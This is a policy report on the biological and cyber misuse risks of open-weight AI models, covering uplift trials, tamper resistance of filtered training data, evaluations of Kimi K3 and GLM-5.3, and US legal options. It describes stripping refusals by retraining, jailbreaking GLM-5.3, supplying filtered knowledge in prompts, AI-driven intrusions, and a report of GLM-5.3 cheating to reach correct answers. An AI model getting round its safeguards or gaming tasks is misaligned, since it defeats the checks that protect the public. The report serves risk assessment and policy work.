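Almost 90 per cent of the study's participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. Publishing the weights of an equally capable model in mid-2025 would therefore have done little to make such information easier to get. The finding may not apply to requests that openly mention weapons, or to closed models with stronger filters.

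In 2025 Anthropic ran a trial closer to an attack, in which participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those who had only the internet. Zhang and colleagues say the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put the model under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards. They also criticise earlier uplift studies for their very small samples, often only 8 to 10 people. Anthropic's trial did not test whether participants could carry out their plans, which an attacker would also need to do.

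### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on practical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants came to a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

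Participants worked on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. Together, these tasks stand in for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants how to do them. They received a goal for each task and a list of materials that included irrelevant ones, and they could make as many attempts as they wanted. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

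The main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks, from growing cells to producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). That difference could easily be due to chance.

Other results favoured the group with models. In that group, 68.8 per cent completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance by the usual standard. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a statistically significant difference. People with models also finished the task about six days earlier. When Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

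Very few people finished the hardest tasks, so Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that access to models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have made success somewhat less likely or more than doubled the chance of it, but they probably did not triple it.

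Multiplying 1.4 by itself for each stage of a real attack would not give the total effect. For the three central tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio of only 1.32, with a similarly wide interval. An attack would also include stages that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and models might help much more or much less with those.

The trial's main weakness is its low statistical power. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group to complete the central tasks. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A standard calculation suggests that a reliable test of such an effect would need about 300 to 400 people in each group. The result is good evidence against a very large benefit for beginners, but it does not rule out a smaller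 one.

### Why high scores did not carry over

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why the models did well on written tests but helped little in the laboratory. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language. A trained scientist can ask a model an equally precise question and recognise a bad answer, but a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice that a reagent is wrong.

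The work also requires tacit knowledge, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model.

Hong's participants may have used the models poorly. Four in ten people in the model group never uploaded a picture of their work, and those who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. Zhang and colleagues found further evidence of poor use, since models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. Someone who used the models more skillfully might therefore gain more than Hong's participants did.

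The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often supplied wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task. People with access to models first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the correct ones. Help with the easier stages does not let someone complete the process if they still fail at a harder one.

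Better models could remove some of these obstacles sooner than others. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make fewer mistakes with sequences and procedures, and they expect people to get better at using AI. Beginners' lack of manual practice will probably remain an obstacle for longer. Trained scientists already have much of that practice, so a null result among beginners is weak evidence that models would not help experienced people.

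### How old the tested models are

Participants in Zhang's and Hong's studies used models from the first eight months of 2025. GPT-5 became available in the laboratory trial on 7 August, two weeks before the trial ended. By early December 2026, GPT-5 was 16 months old, and no similar trial with a 2026 model appears to be public.

Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. It is a reasonable starting point for estimating what beginners could do with the chatbots of mid-2025. Governments cannot use it to judge what Kimi K3.1 Pro adds, especially for people with several years of training.

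### OpenAI's worst-case study of an open model

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to stop refusing and to do better at biology. They assumed an attacker with experienced engineers and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This is a more realistic test of an open-weight model than counting its refusals.

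The altered model almost never refused, and its biology scores rose substantially. It still did worse than o3 on most of the tests and worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The altered version of gpt-oss was slightly ahead overall, but on most tests at least one of these Chinese models already scored about as well as the version OpenAI planned to publish. They concluded that the release would add only slightly to the biological capability already publicly available. This conclusion helped persuade OpenAI to release the model.

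Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the Chinese models for biology or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so the comparison understates what those models could do. This somewhat strengthens the case that gpt-oss added little to what open-weight models could already do. But it also means nobody had measured the worst case for the models already released.

### The missing tests of new Chinese models

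*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) assesses 32 models for biosecurity risks, including the Chinese models Kimi K2, GLM-4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and several Qwen3 models. The researchers queried Kimi K2 and GLM-4.6 on 20 March 2026, four months before Kimi K3 appeared. DeepSeek-V3.2 dates from December 2025, so these models are a generation or more behind the strongest models now available to download.

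Official tests of newer Moonshot models focus on subjects other than biological risk. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, published by NIST, was about cyberattacks. CAISI had earlier tested Kimi K2 Thinking on cyber tasks, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models, but a model that answers more of these questions does not necessarily give useful answers.

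*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), a small independent study, did cover knowledge with possible harmful uses. It tested the model through Moonshot's own service and through another host that ran the published weights without Moonshot's filter. The filter's effect is difficult to isolate because the model's step-by-step reasoning was on in the first setup and off in the second. Like the larger study, the audit examined the model's answers, not what people could do with them.

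No public study appears to have measured whether Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro or any other Chinese model from 2026 improves people's biological work. ChinaTalk states that leading Chinese models match Western ones on tests of biological ability, but even if that holds for the newest releases, it does not show whether they improve people's work. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes SecureBio's efforts to move from testing a model's knowledge of biology to testing whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. The most direct evidence would come from a trial like Hong's that used a strong open-weight model with its refusals removed and included people with some laboratory training.

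### When open models might match Mythos 5

Without such tests, the best available guide is American companies' judgements of their own models. In its 9 June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not reached CB-2, the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

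The judgement is relevant to open weights because it concerns the model without its safeguards. If Moonshot published an equally capable model, a well-resourced group could run it without safeguards, and server costs would be a minor obstacle.

When that might happen depends on how far open models trail in biology. If the lag is four months, as Epoch AI estimated for models in general, an open model would have caught up with Mythos 5 in early October 2026. If it is seven months, the upper end of UK AISI's range for cyber tasks, an open model would catch up in early January 2027. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, between those dates, so one cannot tell from these estimates whether that model has caught up with Mythos 5 in biology.

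There are reasons to think it has not. Kimi K3.1 Pro is far behind the leading closed models on computer-based scientific research tasks, and its developers may have spent most of their effort on programming. But gpt-oss came close to OpenAI's best closed model in biology, and further training can improve a published model. Anthropic's conclusion is also a judgement based on many kinds of evidence, so there is no single score that another model would have to match.

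Companies have been cautious about declaring a model safe in biology. In 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as having reached the "High" threshold for biological capability, and Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Open models have since outscored that generation of models on general tests. If their biological abilities have improved as much, anyone can now download models that the two companies would have guarded closely in 2025.

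But Hong's participants had access to Claude Opus 4 without its biological filters, and they were no more likely to complete the central tasks than people using the internet. A model can cross a company's threshold without enabling many beginners to succeed. The companies set their thresholds so that they act before they are certain of the danger. If an open model reached one, that would be a good reason to run a laboratory trial, but it would not by itself show that p₁ had risen much for amateurs.

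Mythos 5 raises a different concern because Anthropic's warning is about well-resourced actors, who start with a higher chance of success and are better able to judge a model's advice. There are probably fewer of them than amateurs, and some could succeed without AI. For this group, the tests of expert knowledge may be a better guide than a trial with undergraduates, but neither measures how much time or how many failed experiments a model would save them.

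### Why cyberattacks are easier to observe

The evidence of misuse is much stronger for cyberattacks. The American security company CrowdStrike reported on 29 October 2026 that a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda had targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the attackers got into about 140 of them, including cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. CrowdStrike confirmed further activity inside nine of the organisations, where the attackers installed a hidden means of access and searched the networks.

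The group used ARTEX, a program that connects a language model to hacking tools and divides an intrusion among several AI agents. ARTEX ran mainly on a DeepSeek model. A CrowdStrike executive said that a person typing commands by hand usually manages up to 40 an hour, whereas the company saw more than 1,500 an hour with ARTEX. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* adds that 19 of the targets were American organisations in fields such as medicine, semiconductors and defence. CrowdStrike expects such tools to let small teams attack many targets at once.

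iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that a human operator directed the attacks. The group also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify, and ARTEX's documentation suggests that it can work with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It is unclear whether the attackers ran downloaded DeepSeek weights or paid for DeepSeek's API. The case shows that a Chinese model helped people attack more targets at once, but it is weaker evidence that they could do so because DeepSeek had published the weights.

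The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 also says that Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine work to AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. TeamT5 could not always tell which model the groups used, and they may have had other reasons to become more active.

AI greatly increases the number of attempted cyber operations, most of which do limited damage. Each stage of biological work takes days or weeks, so one person cannot pursue 200 attempts in parallel. The fear in biology is that AI could slightly raise the chance of a very rare and much more harmful event.

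Such a change would be almost impossible to see in the record of actual attacks. In the invented example, people make 0.6 attempts a year after the release, each with a 1.5 per cent chance of success. That is 0.009 successful attacks a year, or one every 111 years on average, compared with one every 200 years without any model. No publicly known biological attack has involved significant help from an open-weight model, but several decades without a successful attack would be consistent with either rate.

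## Whether safeguards can survive in downloadable weights

A developer could settle much of the dispute over open weights by publishing a model that does ordinary work well but doesn't help anyone make a pathogen or break into a network, even after strangers retrain it. Researchers call the ability to withstand such retraining tamper resistance, and the refusals that most developers rely on lack it.

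### Refusing and not knowing

A language model first learns from a huge collection of text, and what that text contains about viruses or software flaws becomes part of its weights. The developer then teaches it to refuse by training it further on examples of dangerous requests followed by refusals. This changes the model's answers but leaves most of its knowledge in place.

Anyone who has the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, or download a copy that someone else has altered. CAISI noted in its report on GLM-5.2 that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. Refusals in an open model therefore protect mainly against casual misuse. They still work when a company hosts the unaltered model for its customers.

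Some researchers try to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, using a technique called unlearning. They train the model to do badly on one subject while keeping its other abilities. The knowledge often returns after a little retraining, which suggests that unlearning hid it without removing it.

A developer can instead keep dangerous material out of the training data. Someone who wanted the model to help with a weapon would have to teach it the subject, which takes more work than removing a refusal. But filtering has to happen before training, so it cannot repair models that people have already downloaded.

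### The "Deep Ignorance" experiment

The best-known test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by the non-profit research group EleutherAI and UK AISI. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, using ordinary data for some and data without documents on the parts of biology most useful for making a weapon for others. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, then a small language model to select which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing power needed for training.

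The filtered models did much worse on questions testing knowledge related to biological threats, but the researchers saw no loss on tests of unrelated abilities. This matters commercially because a developer has little reason to filter its data if customers get a worse model.

The researchers then retrained the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, which used 300 million tokens. In each step, the software processes a batch of text and then adjusts the weights. Models protected by earlier methods, which developers apply after the main training, withstood less than a tenth as much retraining.

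This was a large improvement on earlier methods, but the retraining was still cheap. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token, it took about

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

One Nvidia H100 chip, running at 40 per cent of its top speed, could do that in about nine hours. At the $2 an hour Hyperstack charges per chip, this would cost less than $20. Collecting 300 million tokens of suitable text would be harder than paying for the computing. The experiment shows that filtering makes tampering harder, but not that it would stop a group with a large budget and expert help.

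The tested models were also small. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights, and a more capable model might infer some of the missing knowledge from related biology that the filter left in. Like the other tests of knowledge, the questions in *Deep Ignorance* did not measure whether a model could guide a person through laboratory work.

### When the user supplies the missing information

*Deep Ignorance* also found a weakness that someone could exploit without changing the weights. A filtered model could use the missing information to answer when the researchers included it in the prompt. A user could do the same by pasting in a scientific paper or connecting the model to a search engine.

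How much this matters depends on the user. A trained virologist may know which papers to look for, while a beginner may not recognise the right one. But an agent that searches the web can do part of this work for a beginner, and most strong models released in 2026 can work as agents. Filtering would still help where the information is secret or exists only as unwritten practical experience, although such information is also less likely to be in the training data.

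The same weakness makes filtering easier for legitimate scientists to accept, because a vaccine researcher could give a filtered model the papers it needs. A developer could also let approved laboratories use an unfiltered version on the developer's servers.

Like withholding weights, filtering by one company helps only until another publishes an equally capable model without it. But developers may find filtering easier to agree on, because they could all keep publishing.

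### What the British and American governments found in Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 shortly after its launch and published the results through NIST on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights. The two institutes ran only some of their usual cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They switched off the safeguards around the closed American models to measure those models' full capabilities. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop or carry out attacks.

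ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets towards a working attack using 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, and GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model at cyber tasks, scored 24 per cent. The most cyber-capable American models averaged about 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

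The other test was the simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32 on average, six steps behind Kimi K3. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

NIST concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation had no defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contained a route its designers had deliberately left open, so a well-defended company would be a harder target.

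The assessment does not give Kimi K3's lag in months. UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months, also from July, came from tests of earlier open models. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months before GLM-5.2. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

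### Z.ai's two-week review

The July results were soon out of date. On 14 August Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a paid service and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It wanted the time to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation and that Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

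Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2. Its figure for GLM-5.2 agrees with the one UK AISI and CAISI obtained, which makes its figure for GLM-5.3 more believable. According to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, the company said it had kept the same base model and improved it through more training on a wider range of tasks. Further training can therefore greatly increase a finished model's hacking ability, at least when an experienced developer does it.

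Z.ai also used its AI systems to search 269 open-source projects with Chinese security teams. They reported 2,436 flaws and rated 1,097 of them medium or high severity. Z.ai notified the affected projects, and only 53 of the findings were public when it launched the model. This gave the projects a chance to make repairs before attackers could download GLM-5.3, but two weeks is a short time to fix thousands of flaws. Anthropic began giving selected defenders its Mythos model in April, and they found more than 10,000 flaws with it before a comparable open-weight model appeared.

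Outside tests confirm that GLM-5.3 is strong at cyberattacks. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's (日本時事新聞, 2026, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*). The security company Irregular reported that the model succeeded at multi-stage attacks and, in separate tests, violated its instructions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

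In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so independent replication would be valuable. They also acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

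Stronger refusals would have made GLM-5.3 safer on Z.ai's own service and on other hosts, but anyone running the weights privately could still have removed those refusals. No outside body appears to have published a check of Z.ai's review, so it is unclear what the company changed during the two weeks. After the review, Z.ai still released a model with strong hacking skills and weak safeguards.

### Filtering in Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4

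Moonshot and Tencent went further in the autumn by limiting what their models learned, partly under pressure from the Chinese government. Moonshot removed cyber-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and from the practice tasks used later in training, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The company said it aimed not to publish weights that would advance "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

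Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5 per cent. The restricted model failed twice as often but still did better than Kimi K3, so Moonshot slowed the growth in its models' hacking ability without reversing it.

This is probably about what to expect from filtering in this field. Anyone who understands how software works already knows much of what is needed to break it, and customers pay for that understanding. Moonshot says it retained the model's general coding skills, many of which also help attackers.

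Nobody outside Moonshot had verified the results when the company announced them in October, and no independent test appears to have followed. To repeat the comparison, outsiders would need Moonshot's internal test and the unrestricted version of the model. But they can run ExploitBench on the published weights and compare the result with Kimi K3's 32 per cent. They could also retrain the model on hacking tasks to see how quickly it catches up. Moonshot's published comparison doesn't cover such retraining, so it provides no evidence of tamper resistance.

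Tencent released Hy4 in early November. The company said it had limited the model's cybersecurity training data to "defensive" material and filtered out material on developing attacks, reverse engineering and penetration testing, according to The Standard's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Tencent's announcement, as The Standard reported it, included no figures for the filtering's effect, and no outside evaluation of the filtering appears to be public.

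Defenders use some of the skills Tencent filtered out. Analysts use reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code, to learn what malicious software does. Companies pay penetration testers to attack their systems and find weak points. A security team like Hugging Face's might therefore find Hy4 less useful than GLM-5.2 during an attack, even if Hy4 accepted every request.

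Alibaba reduced its recent models' offensive abilities too, Ding and Anderson report. Outsiders cannot retrain its newest flagship, because the company withheld the weights.

### Whether the same could work for biology

Chinese developers do not appear to have announced a comparable reduction in biological ability for any open-weight model. In its statement on Hy4, Tencent mentions the risks of advanced "cyber and biological capabilities", but the filtered subjects it lists all concern cybersecurity. The reviews and tests of GLM-5.3 described above also concerned hacking.

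The closest example among released models is gpt-oss, from the American company OpenAI. OpenAI filtered some hazardous biology out of the training data, but the model's biology scores still rose when the company retrained it for its worst-case study. That study did not compare the model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one, so it cannot show how much the filter helped.

Filtering training data may work better in biology than in cybersecurity. Few customers need a model that knows how to make a virus more dangerous, so a developer gives up less by leaving that material out. Restoring the ability would also be harder, because a model can practise hacking on a computer but not laboratory work. Someone retraining a filtered model would depend mostly on existing text, and *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a modest amount is not enough to restore the ability.

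A laboratory trial of a filtered model would have to cover the known ways around a filter. Testers would need to remove the model's refusals, retrain it on biology with a realistic budget, and connect it to a search engine.

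## Whether American measures would stop publication

Filtering needs the developer's cooperation, and the United States cannot order Moonshot or DeepSeek to provide it. American proposals therefore target those subject to American law, such as companies that use or host Chinese models, government buyers, and chip suppliers. As of mid-October 2026, Washington had not banned the commercial use of Chinese open-weight models (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). In July, Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) reported that a senior official had hinted at further executive action over Chinese models.

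Of the measures below, only the rule on renting chips has taken effect.

| Measure | Legal basis | Whom it binds | Status | Most likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Suppliers of American technology to the listed company | Panel approved DeepSeek in 2025; administration held off | Developer finds it harder to buy chips and software |
| Security advisory | None needed | Nobody | Officials considered it | Cautious companies choose another model |
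| Liability for hosts | Unclear, probably emergency powers | American companies that host Chinese models | Officials considered an order in 2025 | Hosts drop the models |
| Supply-chain rule | Emergency powers, through a 2019 executive order | Companies that sell or host the models in the US | Commerce drafted rules in 2025 | Hosts and large users drop the models |
| Sanctions under emergency powers | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Americans dealing with the named company | An option, not a published proposal | Payments and contracts stop |
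| Disclosure rule | Not announced | Companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion in November 2026 | Some companies switch to avoid publicity |
| Procurement bans | New legislation | Federal agencies and their suppliers | Bills not law in mid-October 2026 | Contractors switch |
| Senator Hawley's bill | New legislation | Anyone importing Chinese AI technology | Introduced in January 2025, not law | Legal use largely ends |
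| Remote-access chip rule | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Chip suppliers and data centres abroad | In force since 19 November 2026 | New flagship models arrive later |

### The Entity List

American suppliers need a licence to send goods, software or technology covered by US export rules to a company on the Entity List. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel approved listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025. By June 2026 the administration had still not listed them, to avoid friction with Beijing. A State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations, so the case against it did not depend on its publishing weights.

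A listing can be severe for a company that needs American hardware, because officials normally start from a presumption of denial when reviewing licence applications, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. The same article describes an additional label, Footnote 4, which extends the restriction to foreign-made products that rely on American technology. Chinese developers already need licences for the most advanced chips, but in January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved some chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). A listed company would probably lose the benefit of that change.

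Published weights would remain legal to use after a listing, because the list controls what Americans send to a company, and downloading a file sends the company nothing. Axios therefore overstates the effect on published weights when it describes a listing as effectively cutting off American access without a licence. An American host might still need a licence to exchange technical information with the developer, and many companies would avoid a listed supplier to protect their reputations.

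BIS added Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer then called Zhipu, to the Entity List in January 2025. Z.ai has since published the weights of GLM-4.7, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its systems. A developer can therefore keep publishing after a listing and still find American users. This single case can't show how a listing would affect DeepSeek, particularly since R1's success, in the same month as Z.ai's listing, gave Z.ai a reason to publish.

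### Warnings, liability and supply-chain rules

The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an advisory discouraging the use of Chinese models, according to Axios. Agencies need no special legal authority to publish advice, and nobody would have to follow it, but a bank's compliance department would find it hard to ignore. Dean Ball of OpenAI predicted this approach, in which officials create "enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off". He also warned against frightening the large cloud companies away from Chinese models, because start-ups would then turn to "sketchier providers", The Decoder reports.

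The executive order that officials considered in 2025 could have stopped publication. It would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. No host can honestly guarantee that a model has no hidden behaviour, so a large cloud company might have decided that the income from Kimi was not worth an open-ended risk. The order would have needed a statute, because a president cannot create new liability between private companies by order alone.

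The Commerce Department drafted separate rules in the summer of 2025 to keep Chinese open models out of American supply chains. The Decoder reports that advisers who favoured lighter regulation blocked them, and that Kimi K3 and White House staff changes later helped supporters of restriction regain influence. Commerce's authority comes from a 2019 executive order that lets it prohibit dealings in information technology from countries it classes as foreign adversaries. In 2024 it used this power to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States or updating copies already installed there. People who kept using the software faced no penalty.

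Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, so the Kaspersky ban also reduced the value of existing copies. Applying the same rule to Kimi would stop American companies from selling access to it, but a downloaded copy would stay useful for months.

The 2019 order rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. A president could use the act directly to forbid Americans from paying or contracting with Moonshot. But Congress exempted "information or informational materials" from the act, and in 2020 federal judges blocked restrictions on the Chinese-owned app TikTok partly because of that exemption. Courts have not settled whether the exemption covers model weights. A court might see them as published information, or as a working product like other software.

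### Government purchasing

A government can choose what it buys much more freely than it can control what its citizens download. The China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October 2026, would bar federal agencies from buying or using models from "foreign entities of concern". Zhou points out that the ban would also cover software built on those models, with limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The White House budget office would have 60 days to write the rules.

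Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would apply to the Defense Department and names DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba, Tencent and several other companies. It also covers "derivative models", those made from a restricted model by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. A provision like this could force Cursor to choose between using Kimi and keeping its customers in the defence industry.

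Officials would have trouble enforcing the derivative rule. They could often recognise a fine-tuned copy of Kimi, because most of its weights would match the original. A distilled model would be harder to recognise, because its weights are different and its developer may have mixed Kimi's answers with material from many other sources. The government would depend largely on its suppliers' declarations. A supplier with a valuable contract has good reason to be careful, which is why Zhou expects these bills to reduce the use of Chinese models beyond the companies they cover.

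### Senator Hawley's bill and the First Amendment

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the broadest proposal in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1. His bill would prohibit imports of AI technology and intellectual property developed in China, exports of American AI to China, joint research and investment. News outlets ran headlines warning that people could go to prison for 20 years for downloading DeepSeek. That is the maximum criminal penalty for wilful violations of export-control law, and the outlets assumed that a court would treat a download as an import. The federal appeals court in *ClearCorrect* refused to treat data as imported articles under trade law, but Hawley's bill refers to technology and intellectual property, so a court might read it more broadly. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

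Any law against downloading or sharing weights would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. NTIA's *Policy approaches* notes the argument that sharing weights deserves the protection some courts have given open-source software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case because no programmer writes them or can read them. But researchers study and discuss them, and an American scientist could argue that the government was violating her right to receive a foreign publication. The Supreme Court recognised a similar right in 1965, when it struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

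The government's best precedent is from January 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores and hosting companies. The court relied on the risk that TikTok would pass Americans' personal data to China. A model running on an American company's own servers does not create that risk, so officials would have to show a different danger, such as the model helping people make weapons. A narrow rule for hosting companies, based on test results, would be easier to defend than a general ban on Chinese model files.

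Earlier American export controls did not cover published weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the last days of the Biden administration, controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models. *The open weight paradox* compares this approach to restricting access to a factory while its blueprints are online. Even if the rule had covered open models, it would have governed exports from the United States, whereas Moonshot uploads its files from China. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed the control on weights.

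### Kim's condition

In *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, Kim sorts the American options into four broad classes of intervention. She makes the first three, but not the fourth (Level 4), conditional on the government first finding the risk unacceptable. She wrote the framework for biology but says the interventions would suit any kind of misuse, including cyberattacks.

Her condition would rule out most of the measures in the table for now, unless they belong to Level 4, because officials proposed them over military links, alleged copying and fears for supply chains. No American agency appears to have published a finding that a Chinese model gives unacceptable help with biological weapons, and one would be hard to make without the tests described earlier. If the government waits for a finding about a model that is already public, the measure can affect only the model's hosts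 and the developer's next release.

### The rule on rented chips

The United States can influence Chinese developers more directly through the chips they train on. BIS has restricted the sale of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still use them in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers of chips as data centres there rented computing time to Chinese customers.

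The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

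12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* gives a matching figure of roughly 750 H100s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the equivalent for Nvidia's newer chips at about 330. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one.

A developer that stayed just below the limit could hardly train a flagship model. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Kimi K3 probably took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and

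10²⁵ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 33 million seconds,

or a little over a year. Fine-tuning an existing model would take far less. The same chips could also run more than 20 copies of Kimi K3 at 32 chips each, which would serve some paying customers but not a mass market.

The rule binds chip suppliers and the data centres that hold the chips, including foreign ones. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that even a data centre whose chips were in place before November needs permission if it later begins to use them for Chinese customers above the limit. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that renting chips to train a model for a Chinese company also counts, which makes it harder to work through an intermediary. Shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia,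 Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, with exceptions for American companies.

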